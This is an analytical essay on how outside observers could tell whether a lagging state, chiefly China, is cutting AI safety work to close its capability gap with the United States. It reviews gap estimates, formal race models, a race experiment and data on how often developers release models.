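# Observable indicators that a lagging AI state is trading safety for speed

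## What it means for a lagging state to trade safety for speed

American companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Researchers call a model at or near the highest capability of its day a frontier model. A lagging state, or laggard, is a country whose best models measurably trail the leading country's. The capability gap is the time between the leader's best model reaching a given level and the laggard's best model reaching it, which analysts usually state in months.

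Checking a new model for dangerous abilities takes time, and officials in a country that is behind may think they have none to spare. Some people therefore expect a lagging country to skip safety work to catch up. The strong form of this claim is that a wider gap makes the country more reckless, but writers more often claim only that being behind at all encourages risk-taking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This leaves open whether being ten months behind is worse than being three months behind. The closest thing to direct support for the strong form is a stylised race experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Formal models such as *International Races for Risky Technologies*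 (2022) treat relative position as one influence among several.

The claim matters because the United States has policies that aim to widen the gap. The main one is export control, which restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If the claim is right, each month these controls add to the American lead gives Chinese developers more reason to be careless, even as it gives American developers more time to be careful. The harm from a careless release would also cross borders, especially if anyone can download the model.

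People disagree about whether to count chip controls as a safety policy. Zilan Qian has objected that the label damages the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere, and *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends it in reply. A more basic dispute is whether the controls widen the gap between the United States and China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judges in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the American lead is holding and the controls are working. A July 2026 article in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening restrictions opened no durable gap, and that the gap narrowed. If the Lawfare article is right, the claim that falling behind makes a state reckless could be true without being an argument against chip controls.

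*2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes the opposite claim, that a neck-and-neck race discourages caution. If Chinese labs are level or close behind, it argues, firms in both countries feel more pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a stake in the answer, because Chinese labs are its commercial rivals, it accuses them of copying American models on a large scale, and the policies it asks for (tighter chip controls, action against copying, promotion of American AI abroad) would hold them back. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the argument implicates American firms as well as Chinese ones. But the evidence Anthropic presents alongside it, chiefly that few Chinese labs publish safety results,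 shows only a low level of safety practice at one time, which is consistent with both claims. Telling them apart would require evidence of whether safety practice improves or worsens when the gap changes.

The two claims also apply to partly different groups. The first is about the lagging state's government and the firms under it, while Anthropic's is about firms in both countries and regulators in the leading one. The claims could both be true, in which case a wider gap would reassure Washington but alarm Beijing. A leader can also fear for its position as much as a laggard does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground. If American and Chinese developers drop the same precautions in the same months, lagging is a poor explanation for either group's behavior.

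### Four conditions

Trading safety for speed means giving up a safety measure one would otherwise have taken, in order to develop or release sooner. The trouble is with "otherwise", since no outsider can watch the world in which the laggard was not behind. It helps to split the definition into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. A safety measure fell below the actor's own earlier or stated standard, allowing for how dangerous the system is.
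2. Dropping the measure saved time.
3. The capability gap was the reason for dropping it.
4. The state ordered the drop, encouraged it or knowingly allowed it.

An actor's safety practices should be compared with its own standard, not a foreign one. If Chinese labs had always tested less than American labs, a comparison with American practice would suggest every year that they were trading safety for speed, regardless of how the gap between the two countries changed. The comparison should also account for how dangerous each model is. A lab can run fewer checks on a less dangerous model without lowering its standard, but it does lower its standard if it runs the same light checks on a far more dangerous one.

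The requirement that the drop save time excludes some real lapses. Suppose a lab cancels a two-week test that would have run while its engineers were preparing the launch anyway. The release date stays where it was, and whatever the lab gained, it was not speed. (A lab short of chips is different. Tests use computing power that could go to training, so cancelling them may bring the next model forward.)

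Motive is the hardest part to establish, because Chinese developers have many reasons to hurry that are unrelated to the United States. They compete with each other, and some also answer to shareholders. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen about tenfold, to $65 billion, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Such a firm might rush out a model even if China were ahead. If it gave up no safety measure to do so, that would be ordinary competition, which includes working faster, spending more and copying rivals.

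The definition has a weakness when a lab has never tested anything. If the lab signed a pledge to test, it has fallen below a stated standard and meets the first condition. If it promised nothing, it has no standard to fall below and the definition excludes it, even though a company founded last year might have skipped testing from its first day precisely because the country was behind. A national rule can partly fix this, since a government that knowingly lets the company ignore the rule has lowered a standard of its own.

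A lab may also drop its tests because its leaders do not believe in the risk. This is careless, perhaps dangerously so, but it does not meet the condition on motive because the gap did not cause it. The leaders' scepticism is more credible if they had voiced it for years than if they first voiced it in the month a rival pulled ahead.

A lagging developer's model often reaches a level of ability that has already been public for half a year, so the developer can reasonably test it less than the leader tested the first model at that level. This justification is weaker if the model is well behind in general but closer to the front in one dangerous field. It is also weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many Chinese developers release such models. Users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model, so it may warrant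 more care than a closed model of equal ability.

Finally, a firm may rush against its government's wishes. Even if the first three conditions hold and the firm is reckless, the state has not traded safety for speed. That changes if officials learn what happened and let it continue, because knowingly permitting the trade is enough. An observer therefore has to establish when the government knew, and a public reprimand does not prove that officials disapproved in private.

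### Measuring the gap

"Capability gap" has two senses in the literature. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower, uses the term for the distance between their capabilities. It uses "calendar lag" for the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The gap in months is a calendar lag.

The research group Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates of the gap between the United States and China. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Measured this way, the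 gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then falls suddenly. It can therefore be much larger the week before a big Chinese release than the week after, even if neither country's rate of progress has changed.

That series stops around the end of 2025. Two partial substitutes cover 2026. The first is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. It is a fair proxy for China against the United States as long as the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not, but it is getting worse because Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary. The second comes from government testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) each test individual Chinese models to see which earlier American model they match.

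| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hacking ability | about 4 |
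| AISI | July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hacking ability | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking ability | 6 to 7 |

These figures suggest that the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind through most of 2026. They do not establish a trend, because almost every row uses a different measure.

Other estimates of the gap were much smaller. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its first place in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, and more likely six, because the model probably did better on benchmarks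 than in practical use. The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models in hacking. The longer estimates look sounder, since first place in one kind of coding is weak evidence of a model's other abilities.

Developers' own results also tend to make the gap look smaller. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek presented V4 as closer to current American models than CAISI's tests showed. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI scored it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test, which GLM-5.2 could not have seen in training. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the American lead, but the British institute's estimate of the same model's lag in hacking ability ranges from CAISI's figure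 to a longer lag.

The newest reports, from the last quarter of 2026, suggest opposite trends. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a percentage and the second is the top of a projected range in months. Percentage gaps also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a school mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 21.4 percent against GPT-5.5's 40.7 on a test of turning known browser flaws into working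 attacks.

Measuring the gap in months has its own defect, because the same number of months represents more progress when AI advances faster. Mowshowitz calls months "denser now" for this reason. Epoch AI equates its four-month gap for early 2026 with eight index points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### What unreleased models hide

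All of these estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, mostly ones on public sale, but developers have stronger models in-house. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only. CAISI had access to it, and on the browser-attack test it scored 57.2 percent, well above GPT-5.5 and more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's score. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on another hacking test, so the hidden lead was uneven. A comparison limited to public models misses such a lead. Chinese labs may also hold models back, and outsiders know even less about those.

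Release dates cause a subtler problem, because cutting safety testing narrows the public gap even when the laggard's researchers are no further along. The public gap equals the time between the two countries' ends of training, plus the laggard's delay between training and launch, minus the leader's delay. Suppose a Chinese lab finishes training a model six months after an American lab finished an equivalent one. If the American lab tests for three months before launch and the Chinese lab for one, the public gap is four months. If the Chinese lab cuts its testing to a week, the gap shrinks to a little over three months. An observer who compared public gaps with testing practice could then find less testing where the gap is small and take this as support for Anthropic's claim, even though the pattern partly results from how the gap is calculated.

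A government would respond to the gap its officials believe exists, whatever its actual size. After Mythos Preview appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China to a side still sharpening swords while its opponent had set up a Gatling gun. An official who shares that view might act as if the gap were much larger than six months, while one who trusts the 3 percent figure might see little reason to hurry.

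### Indicators and diagnostic value

Outside observers cannot know directly what those officials are thinking, so they have to rely on indicators, which are things they can observe and record repeatedly that may reveal a hidden choice. Five kinds of public evidence could serve as indicators.

- Release timing covers how often developers publish new models and how long they wait between the end of training and launch, a wait that shrinks if they cut checks.
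- Filing rules govern how a company submits a public AI service to China's internet regulator before launch, and a government in a hurry could loosen them.
- Testing before release is the safety work itself, so far as developers or outside evaluators disclose it.
- Government directives can show whether leaders order speed, and whether they attach safety duties to the order or remove them.
- Espionage, chip smuggling and the unauthorised copying of rivals' models show how much a state or its firms will risk to close the gap.

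None of these covers all four conditions. Testing records help show whether a standard fell, and release timing helps show whether anyone saved time, but evidence of motive has to come mostly from directives. Even a proven theft of chip designs doesn't show whether anyone skipped a safety test.

An indicator's diagnostic value is how much more likely it is to appear if a suspicion is true than if it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second. Suppose you suspect that your neighbours have gone on holiday. You learn almost nothing from dark windows at midnight, because the windows would also be dark if the neighbours were asleep at home. Four days of newspapers on the doorstep are stronger evidence, because people who are at home usually pick up their newspapers. A run of quick Chinese releases is like the dark windows, since a lab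 that was merely working hard would produce one too. If a developer promised a particular safety test and then cancelled it a few weeks after a rival's launch, that would be closer to the newspapers, though the cancellation could have another explanation.

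## When theory and experiments expect a laggard to cut corners

To judge how likely a sign would be if a laggard were trading safety for speed, an observer needs some idea of when that trade is worth making. Being behind isn't enough to make it worthwhile, because a country may be so far behind that no shortcut would help, or it may not mind losing enough to risk a disaster. Researchers have built formal models that distinguish these cases, and one recent experiment put people in a simplified race.

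### A race with a shared disaster

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), contains the model that bears most directly on laggards. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon, for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of technical knowledge, from 1 to 3, that the other can see. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a laggard may catch up by waiting.

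In each period, a state either waits or deploys the technology, and a state that deploys may also choose how capable a version to use. A state at knowledge level 2 can deploy a level-2 version, which is at the limit of what it knows, or a level-1 version, which it understands better. Choosing the more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state at level 1 doesn't have this choice, because anything it deploys is at its limit. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

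The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states, meaning how much each minds the other's victory. It lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified calculation shows when a laggard is tempted to deploy. Suppose winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. If the laggard is certain to lose by waiting, waiting is worth −e. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability d, and with probability f the technology has no effect and it loses anyway. Deploying is therefore worth −d − fe, which is better than waiting when e(1 − f) is greater than d. The full model also allows the laggard to catch up while it waits and the leader to cause a disaster, but e(1 − f) still decides the outcome in the paper's main result on laggards. In one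 of the paper's numerical examples, where e is 0.3 and f is 0.5, the laggard can hold back once the risk of disaster passes about 17 percent, compared with 15 percent in the simplified calculation.

Stafford and colleagues use the term low-tech performance for 1 − f, the chance that the laggard's primitive version has any effect at all. Their result has three cases:

- If enmity multiplied by low-tech performance is very small, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
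- If the product is moderate, the laggard waits. The danger rises if it catches up, because the two states then both deploy the version they understand better instead of waiting for mastery.
- If the product is large, the laggard deploys at the limit of its knowledge. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

A laggard with little hope of winning therefore holds back, while a capable and hostile one gambles. Stafford and colleagues compare the gambler to a runner near the end of a race who is close enough to keep trying but can win only by cutting a corner.

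"Far behind" needs care here because the laggard in the main version of the model is always exactly one level behind, while the performance of its primitive technology varies. In an extension with no safe top level, the gap can be large or small. The large gap is the most dangerous position when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest when either is low. The model therefore implies that danger depends on whether a hurried attempt has a real chance of success. That chance usually shrinks with distance, but the model doesn't imply that danger always peaks at some middle distance.

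In the model, making the technology a little safer can also make the race more dangerous. In the example with enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys while one is behind if the most capable version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most capable version they can. This makes a laggard's record harder to interpret, because its safety research could improve in the same year that it starts taking risks it had previously refused.

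Several features of the model fit the Chinese case poorly. Deployment in the model means a state using a technology to gain a strategic advantage, whereas most public evidence about China concerns companies releasing general-purpose AI models. Knowledge in the model grows at a fixed rate, so a state can't speed up by moving researchers from safety to capability and can save time only by deploying early. The model's race also has a finish line. If competition in AI continues with no final winner, a state that falls behind this year can try again next year and has less reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues suggest that in a race that ends when one side gives up, corner-cutting would be greatest around that point, but they leave this to future work.

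### A worked example

The following illustration is much simpler than the model of Stafford and colleagues, and its numbers are invented. A player makes a single choice between careful and reckless play, against a rival whose behaviour is fixed. Careful play wins with probability p. Reckless play causes a disaster with probability d and, if there is no disaster, wins with probability q. Winning is worth 1, the rival's victory costs e, and a disaster costs D. The two choices are then worth:

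- careful play: p − (1 − p)e
- reckless play: −dD + (1 − d)[q − (1 − q)e]

In this example, the disaster causes a loss of 5, and reckless play causes the disaster one time in ten. In the first three rows of the table, e is 1, so losing is as bad for the player as winning is good. In the last row, e is 0, so the player doesn't mind if the rival wins.

| Position | p | q | Careful | Reckless | Better choice |
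|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, e = 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.98 | −1.31 | Careful |
| Close behind, e = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.32 | Reckless |
| Level, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.23 | Careful |
| Close behind, e = 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Careful |

Only the player who is close behind and hostile gains by being reckless. Rearranging the two formulas shows why. Recklessness pays when

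(1 + e)[(1 − d)q − p] > d(D − e).

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. The right side is the chance of disaster multiplied by how much worse a disaster is than a defeat. With e at 1, recklessness is worthwhile only if it adds more than 20 percentage points to the overall chance of winning. It adds 3.5 points for the player far behind, 8.5 for the player who is level, and 34 for the player close behind. With e at 0, it would have to add 50 points, so even the player close behind plays carefully.

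The close-behind player switches from careful to reckless when e passes about 0.36. When e is 1, it would accept up to about a 15 percent risk of disaster.

The pattern depends on the assumption that recklessness helps most when a player is close behind. If a shortcut instead gave the far-behind player a 30 percent chance of winning, reckless play would be worth −0.86, better than the −0.98 from careful play, and that player would gamble too. To apply this reasoning to China, an observer would therefore have to estimate how much rushing a model could improve China's chance of winning. The size of the gap, roughly four to eight months for the best Chinese models through most of 2026, isn't enough to determine that.

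The value of e is also open to dispute. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a country could dominate the others by being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people at every cognitive task. If it couldn't, losing the race would do less harm than advocates of racing assume. But fear of domination raises e whether or not it is justified.

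### An experiment with a simplified race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 2 or 2.4 units a round, depending on the rival's move, while Safe paid 0.6 or 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending with each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, and companies that were level split the prize.

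At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players facing the 90 percent maximum to play Safe more often than those facing 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60 and 90 percent, and attitudes to risk did not significantly predict it.

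The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after players' behaviour had differed from what the original model predicted. That group differed significantly from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more Unsafe play at 60 and 90 percent than at 10 percent. The regression estimates show the opposite, though not significantly, and the paper's theoretical model also predicts the opposite.

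The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han chose after these null results. Patterns found after the fact are sometimes due to chance, so exploratory results need a new experiment to confirm them. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward, and estimates how the odds of playing Unsafe depend on both players' previous moves and on who is ahead.

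The estimated effect of race position depends on the regression specification and on players' previous moves. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third in one specification (p = 0.048). In another, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, the increase was about a quarter and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler regression, without interactions between the variables, also weakly links being ahead with more Unsafe play. One possible reason is that Unsafe play puts a player ahead, so habitual risk-takers would tend to be in the lead regardless of how they respond to falling behind.

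The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just played Safe in a roughly even race, the odds of switching to Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just played Unsafe (p = 0.001 in one specification and 0.002 in the other). This result depends somewhat on the method, because in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, a player's own last move was the best predictor and the rival's last move fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The evidence that people match a rival's carelessness is still stronger than the evidence that they grow careless because they are behind.

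In the game, individuals with no special taste for risk often played Unsafe in a contest that rewarded speed, and many seem to have done so in response to a rival. A few leaders watching one foreign competitor might react similarly. But the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be in a government, where ministries, regulators and companies all have a say and decisions take months. The participants risked only their own earnings and didn't have to answer to a public or a party for causing a disaster. Over half came from South Africa and Poland.

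In the experiment, setbacks struck only players who won or tied, so a player who was hopelessly behind could play Unsafe at no risk. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state with no hope of winning has a reason to hold back because a disaster hurts everyone. The experiment removed that reason and could not test whether people far behind become cautious. It also gave every participant a rival, so it offers no comparison with people developing the technology alone.

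### Rivalry and hidden capabilities

*Safety Not Guaranteed* attributes the danger mainly to the laggard, but in an older model it comes from the leader. That model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), gives each team a capability level and lets it choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to a rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

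If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team's AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader is any safer than that, the second team does better by cutting safety to win. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety. This supports Anthropic's claim that a close race makes both sides careless, though in this model the leader takes the risk.

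The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, which is closer to the usual picture of a reckless laggard. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also find that a disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, view openness more favourably. They model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge improves at its own steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of it. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they can keep to a safe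 pace together, because neither profits after a disaster. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist.

In both patterns, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down in one and races in the other. If this is right, a laggard's speed alone has no diagnostic value. The reasoning depends on the assumption that a follower adds no danger while it stays behind. That is reasonable if the main fear is losing control of the most capable system, but less so if the laggard releases open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

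Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose firms keep new models secret for six months and safety knowledge improves at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that secretly abandons the safe pace then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that firms that can barely observe each other may never stop racing, which makes a disaster certain.

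Armstrong and colleagues reach a conflicting conclusion because the players in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only makes the leader take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, players can respond to each other over time, so information lets each check that the other is holding back. The United States and China compete over time, which favours the second view, but only if they could agree on a pace to keep.

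Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons labs rush, which are that each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three would lengthen this to 69 months. If racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize before the shared-risk problem closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share is 65 percent when averaged over both orders of removal. These figures partly reflect Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

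Gan's model covers labs in general, not laggards in particular, but it suggests why a laggard might see little point in caution. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of a common rule if each published its findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Real open releases don't meet this condition, because labs publish with a delay and keep some research private.

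Rivalry among Chinese developers could also make them reckless, even if there were no gap between countries. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

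The expected length of the race matters too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated players who copy whichever strategies do well. When consistently unsafe players faced a 60 percent chance of a setback, unsafe development took over if the final prize was near, and safe development took over if it was distant. In the short race, with unsafe players moving 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off if all played safe once the chance of a setback passed 33 percent, but unsafe play remained the winning strategy until that chance passed 78 percent.

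### Predictions an observer could check

None of these models was fitted to the behaviour of actual states, and some of them conflict. They do suggest patterns to look for in the public record:

1. Recklessness need not rise steadily with the gap. It may be low while the laggard has no chance, rise sharply once a hurried model could win something important, and fall again when the two countries are level. An observer who looks only for more lapses with each extra month of lag could miss a real effect.
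2. At the same gap, a more hostile laggard should cut more corners. Chinese safety practice should weaken when relations with the United States deteriorate, even if the gap stays the same. European developers also trail American ones, but their governments have less to fear from an American victory, so they should be more careful than Chinese developers at a similar distance. A European laggard might also be careful because it has no chance of winning, which would muddy the comparison.
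3. Lapses should be concentrated where a shortcut offers a real prize. If a Chinese lab is closer to the front in hacking than in general ability, for example, any rushed deployment is more likely there.
4. Careless behaviour should spread between rivals. If the experiment's strongest pattern carries over to states, Chinese developers should drop precautions after American developers visibly drop theirs. If being behind matters in its own right, they should also drop precautions after an American advance that involved no loss of caution.
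5. The leader should become less careful as a strong follower approaches. This is the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues when capabilities are public, and American developers are the ones to watch for it.
6. Disclosure of a hidden model should change behaviour, but the models conflict about how. News that the rivals are closer than they thought should increase risk-taking if Armstrong and colleagues are right. Regular and prompt disclosure should make restraint easier if Fudenberg and Koh are right.
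7. Corner-cutting should increase when officials come to believe that a decisive prize is near, even if the gap hasn't moved.
8. If domestic competition is the real cause, lapses should follow the number and strength of a developer's Chinese rivals more closely than they follow the American lead.

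## Measuring release cadence and the time from training to launch

Most of these predictions concern change over time, so checking them requires dates. Release dates are the easiest to collect because developers announce their models publicly. They show release cadence, or how often a developer publishes new models, but cadence is only loosely connected with safety because a lab with several teams can release often without rushing any of them. The time from training to launch matters more because most pre-release safety testing happens in that period, but developers publish few of the dates an outsider would need to calculate it.

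### Counting releases

An observer should choose the list of developers before looking at any dates and not change it afterward, then write a rule for what counts as a new model. For each developer, the observer can calculate the average number of days between consecutive releases. The figure for the country should be the average of the developers' averages.

Many published figures instead pool every firm's releases into one stream and measure the gaps in that. Suppose two firms each release a model every 90 days. Together they average one every 45 days. If four more firms enter at the same pace, the pooled interval falls to 15 days, although nobody works faster. With n firms that each release every T days, the pooled interval is T/n, so it can shrink even while every firm slows down:

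| Situation | Firms | Each firm's interval (days) | Pooled interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new firms enter | 2 | 90 | 45 |
| Four enter at the same pace | 6 | 90 | 15 |
| Four enter and everyone slows down | 6 | 120 | 20 |

China's market is filling up in this way. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three prominent companies from other parts of the Chinese technology industry that are starting to build language models, and likens them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

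New entrants do not fully explain the shorter gaps between releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven American and Chinese labs between March 2023 and July 2026. The gap between releases, pooled across labs, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes this largely to more labs entering the field. That seems too strong for the last two years, because the leaders' own gaps fell at a similar rate. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. By contrast, Google's gap widened in 2026, and by July Meta had gone fifteen months without releasing a frontier language model.

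The measured release cadence can depend as much on what counts as a new model as on which firms are included. *70天超10款模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists ten Chinese releases between 1 June and 14 August 2026, or about one every eight days. One of them, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, generates video. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, has the same structure and size as an earlier preview, and DeepSeek redid only the later stages of training. Two more, Tencent's Hy3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813, were finished versions of models already released as previews. Excluding these four leaves six releases in the same 74 days, or one every 15 days.

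Counts of a single company's releases also disagree. For roughly the first half of 2026, Segreto finds that Anthropic released a model every 29 days, while *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from 新智元, another Chinese technology outlet, gives an interval of 46 days. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but an observer who took the earlier months from one count and the later months from the other would find a change in pace that never happened. Segreto's rule is a sensible one to adopt because it leaves out image and video models and counts a family of models launched on the same day once. An observer could add a separate column for retrained versions of old models.

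### American and Chinese cadence in 2026

The most quoted figure comes from a survey by Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) relayed Nikkei's finding in September that the average interval between new models had fallen to 44 days since April, a third of its earlier length, which implies an earlier interval of about 130 days. Nikkei looked at how often each of nine companies updated its high-performance models, so the 44 days is the average gap between releases by the same company, not between releases by any of the nine. Five were American, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and four were Chinese, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

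The average doesn't show which country sped up. If it is a simple mean across the nine firms, it would fit American firms releasing every 30 days and Chinese firms every 62 just as well as American firms every 55 days and Chinese firms every 30. The Nikkei result is good evidence that the industry as a whole accelerated, but no evidence that the laggard accelerated more than the leader.

The count by 新智元 does separate the countries. It covers the 265 days from the start of 2026 to 22 September. Dividing those days by the average number of flagships per developer gives the last column:

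| Developers | Flagship models | Pooled interval (days) | Interval per developer (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | | 33 |
| OpenAI | 6 | | 44 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 14 | 19 | 38 |
| Ten Chinese developers | at least 28 | 9.5 | 95 |

China releases models twice as fast as the two American companies when its developers are pooled, but the average Chinese firm takes more than twice as long between flagships. The per-developer comparison is fairer, but it exaggerates how slow Chinese firms are relative to American ones, because it compares two of the fastest labs in the world with a Chinese group that includes slower ones. Some Chinese developers take less than 95 days between flagships. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 on 12 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 63 days later. That is still slower than Anthropic, which cut its average from 46 days in the first half of the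 year to 26 in the second.

The 2026 figures don't suggest that individual Chinese developers release models more often than the American leaders do. Chinese developers could still be cutting corners, since a firm that skips its tests can be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. But the release cadence of the Chinese industry as a whole is very weak evidence of this, because a crowded market would produce the same burst of releases even if no firm cut corners.

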